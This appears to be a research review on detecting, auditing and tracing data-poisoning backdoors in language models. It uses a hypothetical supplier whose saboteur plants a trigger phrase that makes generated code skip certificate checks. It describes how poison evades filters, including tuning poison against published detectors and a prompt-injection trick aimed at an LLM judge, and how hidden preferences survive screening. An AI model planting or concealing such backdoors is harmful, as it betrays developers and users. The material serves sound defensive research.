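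Reddy and colleagues' filter targets a kind of harm that the developer specifies with examples of unsafe answers. It ranks the training data by how closely each example's gradient aligns with the gradients of those answers. By compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of the model, the team processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. Removing the top-ranked 20% cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% compared with training on all the data, and mostly preserved the models' abilities. The filter also worked better than an LLM judge. But the team aimed to find innocent-looking data that erodes safety, and no attacker was trying to evade the filter.

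In another experiment, closer to Alder's problem, Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code by how well their gradients aligned with a model's harmful answers to other questions. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a secure one 60% of the time with one model and 86.5% with another (chance is 50%). Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so a developer could not obtain these scores before training on the code.

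Even 86.5% is weak when few examples are poisoned. If the scores of good and bad examples followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of Brook's 100 bad pairs would also flag about 3,000 good ones.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 102,000 preference comparisons and broke its internal activity down into features that people can interpret. They picked out 32 safety-related features, such as one that responds to explicit or discriminatory content. A comparison scores low if the answer the annotator chose looks less safe on these features than the one they rejected. Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons improved the reward model's results on a safety benchmark. These scores would probably expose an annotator who keeps choosing openly harmful answers, but an answer that skips a certificate check might not register on any of the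 32 features.

### Checking the supplier as a whole

Some sabotage is detectable only across many examples. Suppose honest annotators choose the longer of two answers half of the time, and one annotator chooses it in 300 of 500 comparisons. No single choice is suspicious, but chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 100,000 tries. The annotator may just like detailed answers, so the total is a reason to look more closely, not proof of sabotage. Alder can compare whole suppliers in the same way, using answer length, vocabulary, the rate of security flaws or the scores from any of the filters above.

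Hidden test questions are a common check on individual annotators. The firm mixes in items whose answers it already knows and looks for people who get them wrong. Someone who guesses on 20 two-way comparisons has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. But Cole would pass easily, because he can answer every item honestly except those that mention the Lindqvist guideline.

In an agreement check, a second person repeats some of the tasks. If Brook repeats 10% of its tasks, about ten of Cole's 100 poisoned requests will reach a colleague, who will presumably write safe code. Two good programs rarely match word for word, so the reviewer has to compare what the programs do, for example whether both check the certificate. The colleague might also ask what the Lindqvist guideline is, which would be the most useful outcome. If Alder suspects Brook's management, it needs to send the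 repeated tasks to a different firm.

Work on federated learning, where many clients contribute to one shared model, offers a way to judge each supplier as a whole. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses a filter such as SPECTRE to sort whole clients into benign and malicious. One model learns from all clients, while a second, called the shadow model, starts from scratch in each round and learns only from clients that seem benign. The shadow model's training stops early to limit what it learns from malicious clients that the filter missed.

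Alder could do something similar by keeping new suppliers' deliveries in quarantine, outside the main training run, for a while. The delay is useful in itself. Mercor told its staff about its breach a week after the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared, so a customer that held every delivery for a month would have learned of the breach before using anything the intruders might have altered.

During the quarantine, Alder can train one small model on trusted data and another on the same data plus the new delivery, then compare them. The trusted data should include ordinary examples of the same task, because Clarke and colleagues found that some of their backdoors appeared only after they mixed in clean examples of that kind. Alder will still learn nothing about the Lindqvist guideline from the comparison unless a test happens to mention it.

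Starting a new supplier with a small order offers limited protection, since a hundred poisoned examples can be enough to poison a model. A patient supplier could also deliver clean data until its orders grow.

### What false positives cost

A filter with GradSentry's best false positive rate, 0.06%, would flag about 93,000 clean documents in the corpus of 155 million. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flag in 370 would be correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need more than 1,500 hours. At GradSentry's worst rate, 10.6%, the filter would flag more than 16 million clean documents.

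Counting flags by supplier makes them much more useful. If the corpus came from 1,000 equal suppliers, a 0.06% false-alarm rate would produce about 93 false alarms for each. The poisoned supplier would have about 343 flags and stand out. This works only if honest suppliers have similar false-alarm rates, but GradSentry's rate varied more than 100-fold between clean datasets, so a supplier with many flags may just sell unusual data.

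Requiring several warning signs to agree doesn't fully solve the problem either. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that combines six features. On data with no poison, some examples still ranked high on several features at once.

Alder could skip the review and delete whatever the filter flags. For scraped text, losing 93,000 documents out of 155 million would make little difference. But at the prices Barber and Denain reported for reinforcement learning tasks, deleting 10% of a purchased order of 1,000 tasks would discard between $20,000 and $200,000 worth of work. A filter that looks for unusual examples would also probably remove a disproportionate share of rare languages and specialised subjects, which may be what Alder was paying for.

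### The assumption behind every filter

All these methods assume that poison differs from clean data in a way the developer can measure. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), spectral signatures assume that a trigger gives the poisoned examples a common feature, so the model represents them more like one another than like clean examples. Word counts rely on a difference in wording, LLM judges on a difference in meaning, and gradient filters on a difference in how the example would change the model.

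Screening relies on the assumption that poisoned examples differ detectably from clean ones. This is plausible, because the model has to learn something from the poison that it wouldn't learn from clean data. Tran and colleagues challenge attackers to find a way to plant a backdoor without training producing a signature. But the difference might not affect the quantity that a filter measures, or it might be too small in any one example to stand out.

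An attacker who knows the filter can also adapt to it. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding relevant content to the poisoned requests and blending the payload with a normal answer to make the gradients look ordinary, and GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. But they have also published their code, so Cole could write a thousand candidate pairs, run the filter on all of them and submit the hundred with the lowest scores.

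## What screening misses, and the case for testing the trained model

Some poison is too faint to show in any single example. Draganov and colleagues, for instance, passed hidden preferences from one model to another. The second model usually still picked up the preference, even though they gave the defender far more help than Alder would ever have.

### Poison that filters barely touched

The team started from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 everyday requests with answers. For each of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom), they produced a version whose answers carried a preference for the target without openly referring to it. They fine-tuned four students on this data, two of them open-weight models (OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini). They then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite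 religion, president, leader or country. Students trained on clean short answers almost never named the target.

The attack builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to love cats too. The effect nearly vanished when teacher and student came from different model families. Draganov's poison works across families, since answers that Gemma-3 wrote also changed GPT-4.1.

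It is less clear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for their open-weight students, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their results therefore don't show whether training the whole model would also produce the preference.

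They tested eleven defences on the data. One was a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples, which should change very little and so serves as a baseline. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, which in the stronger version was a clean copy of the same dataset. Two used an LLM judge. One judge was given no information about the attack, while the other was given examples and told the target, the method and which model wrote the answers. Another defence used a model to paraphrase every answer. Four looked for unusual examples or clusters, and the last was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison.

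The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data that had been through each defence. The model answered each question once.

| Defence | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% deleted (control) | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Word frequency | 36% | 59% | 84% | 72% |
| Word frequency, with a clean copy | 34% | 57% | 84% | 68% |
| Uninformed judge | 34% | 47% | 62% | 74% |
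| Informed judge | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Paraphrase | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

With only 50 questions, a gap of ten or fifteen points can easily be chance, so most of these results are hard to tell apart from the control. The judges and word counts failed because they found so little to remove. The informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset.

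Paraphrasing seems to have worked better than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal. It more than halved the rate for three of the four targets, though the rate for the UK rose. The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 64% to 44% for Catholicism and from 80% to 60% for Reagan. A developer that has paid experts for their wording might also not want a machine to rewrite all of it. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin and roughly halved the one for Catholicism, but it was trained on samples of the attacker's poison, which a real developer wouldn't have.

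The judges and word counts worked well on older attacks. When a made-up word marked the poisoned examples, both methods caught every one. Two other schemes hide the answer to a multiple-choice question in the wording of a harmless reply. For each scheme, an informed judge removed all 1,035 coded examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones. Each coded example contained a complete message, whereas the hidden preference probably depends on slight habits of wording spread over thousands of answers.

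The experiment disadvantaged the filters in some ways. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, but methods that look for outliers need a clean majority for comparison. A dishonest Brook could deliver such a dataset, but Alder would mix it with other data, and this attack seems to weaken as the poisoned share falls. The four outlier and clustering methods also worked from a general-purpose text model's summary of each example. Some of these methods originally used a network trained on the suspect data, which might have revealed more. The team did not formally test human reviewers, although team members saw nothing odd in the samples.

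The method also doesn't work reliably for every target. The team tried it with 30 public figures on Gemma-3-27B, the largest open model they used. For eight of them, the model named the target at least 20 percentage points more often than before, and for seven it named the target no more often.

### What the theory rules out

A better filter might catch this particular poison, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Their examples come from image classifiers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the altered collection leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared, even though every altered picture was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat.

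They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify the picture as a tennis ball. This is a backdoor by most definitions, even though the training data is exactly as its makers intended.

The same problem could arise with Brook's delivery. If the Lindqvist guideline were a real internal rule at some company for test servers without proper certificates, an honest contractor might have written the same 100 pairs, word for word. Alder could tell honest work from poisoning only by finding out whether the guideline exists and why someone wrote the pairs.

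Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples and argument rather than a proof that every detector must fail. What they prove is conditional. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, written φ. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the model is right on 40% of the examples containing a feature after seeing ten of them and on 46% after seeing eleven, the feature's strength at ten is six percentage points. If the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, an algorithm with theoretical guarantees can find the examples that contain it. That assumption is reasonable for a red square stamped on photographs, but more doubtful for an assistant's training data, where a rule such as answering French questions in French may be much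 stronger than any backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but the attacker it considers trains the model rather than just supplying data. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

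Their first theorem covers an auditor who can only send the model inputs and read the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The second theorem is stronger because the auditor also has the weights and training data, yet still can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor. However, it covers only models built on random Fourier features and a simple type of network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some lattice problems, are hard to solve.

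In this second construction, the trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Brook can't do that, because Alder chooses its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", since spectral methods can detect them. Their theorems are a serious warning to anyone who uses a model trained by a stranger, but they don't show that a data supplier's backdoor is undetectable.

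### The case for auditing the model

The hidden preference was almost invisible in the training answers, but it appeared explicitly in the student models' answers when someone asked for their favourite religion. Training had combined thousands of faint signals into one obvious behaviour. This is the best reason to audit the model as well as the data, since poisoning succeeds only if it changes the model's behaviour.

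An audit also covers every route into the model. Brook's poisoned grader put no unsafe code in any file, but the finished assistant would still write unsafe code. One audit can look for poisoning by all suppliers at once, and it remains possible after the training data is gone. An audit is also harder for an attacker to prepare for than a published filter, because Cole can't test his pairs on Alder's finished model or know what else will go into it.

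The obvious difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an auditor can find triggers in about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous requests as safe, and disparaging a named person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

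The simplest method worked best. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top-ranked trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

These figures overstate how well an auditor would do, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows only whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it. That is enough for single-token triggers, since an auditor can try a model's whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases, and far more phrases as long as "the Lindqvist guideline".

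Gradient-based methods use the model's internals to work out which changes to a prompt would make the bad behaviour more likely, so they don't have to try every phrase. Hughes and colleagues tested three of these methods, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found strings that break almost any model's safety training.

False hits were also common in the token search. In one test on Llama, the median random token produced the bad behaviour on 53% of prompts. A Qwen model meant to sort requests into safe and unsafe gave the wrong label with 97% of random tokens, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. But poor safety training could have the same effect.

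They propose a second test to separate planted triggers from false hits. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal responds to input x, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how changes to the input alter the parameters' influence on that signal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the overall strength of this connection. A planted trigger seems to bypass the usual refusal process, so σ₁ drops when the trigger is present. The test divides σ₁ with a candidate token by σ₁ without it and keeps candidates with a low ratio.

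Keeping only ratios of 0.8 or less removed most of the false hits and almost none of the planted triggers. This is promising, but the paper plots the results for the planted triggers as one average per model size. It also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, so a fixed value would be worth testing on new models.

Some triggers were easier to find because related phrases also worked, so an auditor wouldn't have to guess the exact words. After Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. In contrast, one backdoor made the model disparage Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word needed. A token search won't find this unless the auditor already suspects who the target is.

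### Making the model recite its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search for triggers by extracting candidates from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 sampling settings, which often makes the model produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. It then looks for text fragments that recur in the outputs.

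Next, it scores each fragment x on a few ordinary prompts using

L(x) = average of (γA + δE + ζD)

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the fragment, which is very little for a real trigger. E measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, because a trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves little uncertainty. D measures how likely the model's usual replies remain, and it falls if the trigger has replaced them. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes what the model does.

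The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors in models that gave a fixed hostile reply. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about 5% of the time. The other test, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, is closer to Alder's problem. The scanner detected five of six such backdoors. In one case, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

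The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger because backdoors tend to respond to approximate ones. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the real trigger often set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers. A supplier could try this by including examples in which a slightly altered trigger gets a normal answer.

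The scanner depends on the model reciting the poison, which may not happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that a model has much less to recite when the trigger is a topic and a tone, although the experiment did not test the full scanner. The Microsoft study also covered only backdoors added by fine-tuning models with at most 14 billion parameters. Poison from early in a long pretraining run might be harder to extract.

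Auditors can also watch for triggers after release. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built a simple detector from the difference between a model's internal activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to being a helpful AI. In models with planted backdoors, a prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The detector runs on the prompt before the model replies, so it could block the reply. But it can flag a trigger only when someone uses it, which may be during an attack.

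### Asking the model questions

Auditors without access to the weights can question the model or have another AI question it. Draganov and colleagues tried this on student models with a preference for Reagan. They asked each model directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should or shouldn't mention, then had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. They repeated the audit on student models with a backdoor, which favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The table shows how often the judge raised a concern.

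| Model | Preference always present | Preference tied to a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, not poisoned | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions worked very well on the plain preference, which had passed nearly every filter. They mostly failed on the backdoor, as expected when the questions don't include the trigger. Gemma-3 was an exception, perhaps because some of its preference showed without the trigger, but even then the judge never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

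The problem was hard to identify even when the preference was always present. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3, and none of those of the other two students. Alder would know that something was wrong but often not what it was.

The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns and a third judges the conversation. On a ten-point scale for whether the model needed attention, the students with the plain preference scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4. Telling Petri to look for a backdoor did not help much. The backdoored students scored between 2.3 and 5.2 for signs of one, and the unpoisoned model scored 4.8.

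Another method is to write the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. This raised concerns in every audit of the OLMo student with the plain preference, but in only 10% of audits of the backdoored student and 40% of audits of the unpoisoned model.

### From an audit to the training data

A traceback starts from a bad output, and an audit can supply one before any customer is harmed. If a scan recovers the phrase "the Lindqvist guideline", Alder can search its stored deliveries for it and find all 100 pairs in minutes. The Microsoft scanner might also recover parts of the pairs. But if the audit finds only an unexplained fondness for Reagan, Alder has no phrase to search for and would have to estimate which of many ordinary-looking answers caused it.

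The audit doesn't identify a supplier in either case. The finished model was trained on everyone's data, and the same behaviour could have come from Brook, a scraped website or another AI model's output. It could also be a natural feature, like the tennis ball, that no attacker planted. But if Alder keeps copies of the model from different points in training, an audit can narrow down the period. If the trigger works on one copy but not the one before, the data used between them is the obvious place to look first. This isn't conclusive, because later training can make an earlier backdoor usable, as it did with the agents Hu and colleagues trained.

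### Do audits find only what they look for?

Critics of audits can object that the tests cover only certain behaviours. The ToxScreen auditor knows which behaviour to measure. Draganov's direct questions were about favourites and loyalties, so they could reveal a hidden preference but never a missing certificate check. Even the Microsoft scanner, which can propose candidates without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, confirms them with one of two measures, one for fixed replies and one for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's medical advice might pass both.

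Auditors can reasonably reply, as Hughes and colleagues argue, that defenders do know which behaviours they fear, and a developer can write a fairly short list: leaking data, unsafe code, ignoring safety training, secretly favouring someone. Ruling out the worst of these would be valuable even if others remained. Some evidence also doesn't depend on the list. A model may recite poisoned text whatever the payload is, and Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, which could reveal a change nobody had thought to test for.

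This reply works better for behaviours than for triggers, because an auditor can list the behaviours to worry about but not every situation that might set them off. Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that rely on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words, and their benchmark doesn't include any of these. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one of several defences and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

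How much a clean scan should reassure Alder therefore depends on the kind of backdoor it is worried about. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply. If the scanner catches 88% of these, as it did in Microsoft's test, and rarely raises false alarms, a clean scan should lower that chance to about 1.3%. If Alder instead thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor whose trigger depends on the situation, and the scanner would catch only one in ten of those, a clean scan should lower that chance only to about 9%.

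## The case for tracing a bad behaviour back to training examples

Screening and audits will both miss some poison, so a developer also needs a way to investigate a backdoor after someone has run into it. Suppose a customer complains that Alder's assistant answered a request about the Lindqvist guideline with code that skips the certificate check. Alder can now start a traceback from a request that contains the trigger and a reply that contains the payload, neither of which its screeners and auditors had.

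Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, compare this kind of tracing to the way network engineers trace an attack on a server after it has happened. They point out that screening does not stop an intruder who reaches the data after screening and before training. They argue that tracing also deters attackers, because a single successful trace can expose someone who has got past every other defence. But wrongly tracing an attack to a clean example may lead to a false accusation, which is more serious than the small waste of money when a filter wrongly deletes one.

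### Scoring one example at a time

The ideal test would be to retrain the model without one example and see how much less likely the bad output became. For Alder's half a million pairs, that would take half a million training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model:

influence of example i ≈ (1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

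Here n is the number of training examples, and gᵢ is the gradient vector for example i, the correction that training on it would make to the model's parameters. The vector g is the gradient for the bad output, computed as if that output were a training example. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how tightly the training data as a whole constrains each parameter. The formula uses its inverse because the same push moves a tightly constrained parameter less. A high score means that the example made the bad output more likely.

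Suppose a model has only two parameters and g is (3, 4). One of the Lindqvist pairs has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction as g but is short because the model has already learned the pair. An ordinary pair that the model still gets wrong has the gradient (4, 0). If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, multiplying g by the inverse Hessian gives (0.75, 4). Leaving out the factor 1/n, the Lindqvist pair scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.825. The ordinary pair scores 0.75 × 4 + 4 × 0 = 3, so it ranks first even though it is innocent.

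TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian and looks back over the training run. In its usual form, it multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results:

TracIn = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) g(t) · gᵢ(t)

The size of the training step at checkpoint t is ηₜ, and b is the number of examples in a batch. Each term estimates how much a step on example i would have helped the model produce the bad output. With ηₜ/b set to 1, the final checkpoint gives 2.5 for the Lindqvist pair and 12 for the ordinary one, which is even worse than before. But at an earlier checkpoint, before the model had learned the backdoor, the Lindqvist pair's gradient might have been (3, 4). If the other two gradients were the same then as at the end, the earlier checkpoint would add 25 and 12, bringing the totals to 27.5 for the Lindqvist pair and 24 for the ordinary one.

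GAS (gradient aggregated similarity) divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:

GAS = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) g(t) · gᵢ(t) / (‖g(t)‖ ‖gᵢ(t)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 for the Lindqvist pair at both checkpoints and 0.6 for the ordinary pair.

| Score | Lindqvist pair | Ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.825 | 3 |
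| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 2.5 | 12 |
| TracIn, both checkpoints | 27.5 | 24 |
| GAS, both checkpoints | 2 | 1.2 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, introduced GAS after finding that standard influence methods performed poorly on a test designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Without the zeros in training, the classifiers did little better than guess whether a new zero was a frog or an aeroplane. With them, the classifiers always answered "aeroplane", so the zeros were plainly responsible. Yet influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential images, and none of the standard methods consistently put zeros in the top five. The classifiers had learned the zeros so well that their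 training loss was usually thousands of times smaller than that of the photographs, which made their gradients tiny too. Once Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, every method's top five were consistently zeros, and GAS was the most accurate overall.

All of these methods have a storage problem, because a gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 28 gigabytes per training example at four bytes per number. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the gradients with random projection. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than the model has parameters. If P has the right scale, (Pg) · (Pgᵢ) equals g · gᵢ on average, and the random error shrinks as P gets more rows. A projected gradient of 2,048 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes.

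### Clearing whole groups of examples

Scoring examples individually can also make harmful ones look unimportant. If Brook's 100 pairs teach the backdoor together, removing one pair may change almost nothing. Shan and colleagues therefore test groups of examples.

One traceback system sorts the training examples into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters. It then approximately unlearns a cluster by adjusting the trained model to behave roughly as if it had not been trained on those examples, which takes much less computation than retraining. If the bad output persists, the system rules out that cluster, divides up the remaining examples again and repeats the process until it reaches a small set that the bad output depends on.

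The tracing system was tested against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. Across these attacks, more than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in a test on small images, and on ImageNet they had not finished running after 15 days on four GPUs.

The method could miss poisoned data if there is more of it than the attack needs. Suppose Brook had delivered 200 Lindqvist pairs and the clustering had split them evenly between two clusters. The backdoor might survive the removal of either cluster, and an investigator who checked only whether the bad output still appeared would then clear both. Measuring how likely the output was after each removal would give the investigator a better chance of noticing the poison.

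### Comparing the model's internal activity

Language models are harder to investigate than image classifiers, partly because of their size. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that the effect of one example is spread too thinly over billions of parameters to stand out. Their method, RepT, looks at the model's activations instead. It gives each example a signature made of two vectors from one layer:

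h = [activation at the last token of the request; gradient at the first token of the reply]

The activation summarises what the user asked. The gradient is with respect to the activations rather than the parameters, so it shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that reply. Each training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad output.

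Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 (5%) of them poisoned. In the backdoor test, a two-letter trigger at the start of a request changed the sentiment of the reply more than 99% of the time. In another test, the 250 bad examples were openly harmful answers. A third test used 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained a factual error, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na. The table shows how well four methods ranked the bad examples for a Qwen model, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the poison share. LESS is a gradient method that, like GAS, uses cosine similarity.

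| Method | Harmful answers (5%) | Backdoor (5%) | Silver error (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.116 | 0.054 | 0.656 |
| TracIn | 0.261 | 0.066 | 0.702 |
| LESS | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.330 |
| RepT | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The gradient methods performed close to chance on the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the poisoned and clean examples were. RepT was nearly perfect on all three models. It can also mark the words in a training example that matter most, and for the silver error it highlighted "Na".

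The backdoor test favoured RepT, however. Every poisoned request and every test request had the same trigger in the same place, so any method that represents requests well should group them together. An engineer who guessed that the two letters were the trigger could have found all 250 poisoned examples with a text search, though RepT has the advantage of not requiring that guess. The test contained no innocent examples with the same trigger, so it can't show whether RepT would distinguish them from poisoned ones.

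### Searching for code that does the same thing

CodeTracer, published in July 2026, uses no gradients. Gao, Quan and colleagues designed it for code-completion models (*Beware What You Autocomplete*, 2026). They assumed that the company running the model still has the fine-tuning files but did not keep gradients from training.

CodeTracer works in three stages. First, an outside language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, turns the bad completion into a "fingerprint": the type of flaw, the unsafe code in a standard form, and other ways of writing the same thing. Next, a smaller model converts the unsafe snippet and every function in the training files into vectors. Each file is scored by the similarity of its closest function, so burying one bad function in a long file doesn't hide it. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. Finally, GPT-4.1 reads each of these and decides whether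 it has the unsafe behaviour described in the fingerprint.

Gao and colleagues tried this on eight published attacks and three flaws, one of which was a disabled certificate check, much like the payload in Alder's case. Most attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a share of 0.025%. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged cut the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer also worked with 20 poisoned files among 8 million clean ones.

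CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. For the attacks with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. The flagged files make a good shortlist for a human reviewer, but a flag alone is very poor evidence against a file's author. Some of the wrongly flagged files may contain the same flaw because honest programmers also turn off certificate checks, usually in test code.

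Poison Forensics did badly in the same tests. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poison and wrongly flagged between 68 and 330 files. According to Gao and colleagues, the poisoned code was too similar to clean code to form its own cluster. A method that works on images may therefore not work on text or code.

The researchers also tested CodeTracer against attackers who know how it works. Some padded the malicious function with irrelevant code, and others added comments telling the language model to ignore it. Neither trick had much effect. But the method relies on honest reports. Someone could try to frame an innocent programmer by inventing a bad completion that resembles that person's work, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a human should review reports.

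### Linking texts that have nothing in common

CodeTracer can find only training data that resembles the bad output, so it would miss poison made up of thousands of ordinary answers that carry a hidden preference. Gradients can in principle connect texts that look completely different, because they measure how training on an example changes the model.

SimpleLoRIF, the gradient filter that Reddy and colleagues released in October 2026, offers some evidence for this. In their insecure-code experiment, it linked unsafe code to harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming, which a text search could not have done. Its AUC (the chance that a random insecure example outscores a random secure one) was 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for the other. But the models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, so some of the difference in scores may reflect prior exposure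 to the code.

The method is fast because it keeps very little. It projects the gradient of each layer down to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximates the grid by multiplying two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. This leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

summed over the layers. SimpleLoRIF leaves out the Hessian because the researchers needed only a ranking, not an estimate of what removing an example would do. They settled on the last four blocks of the model because using two was noticeably less accurate and using six or eight added little.

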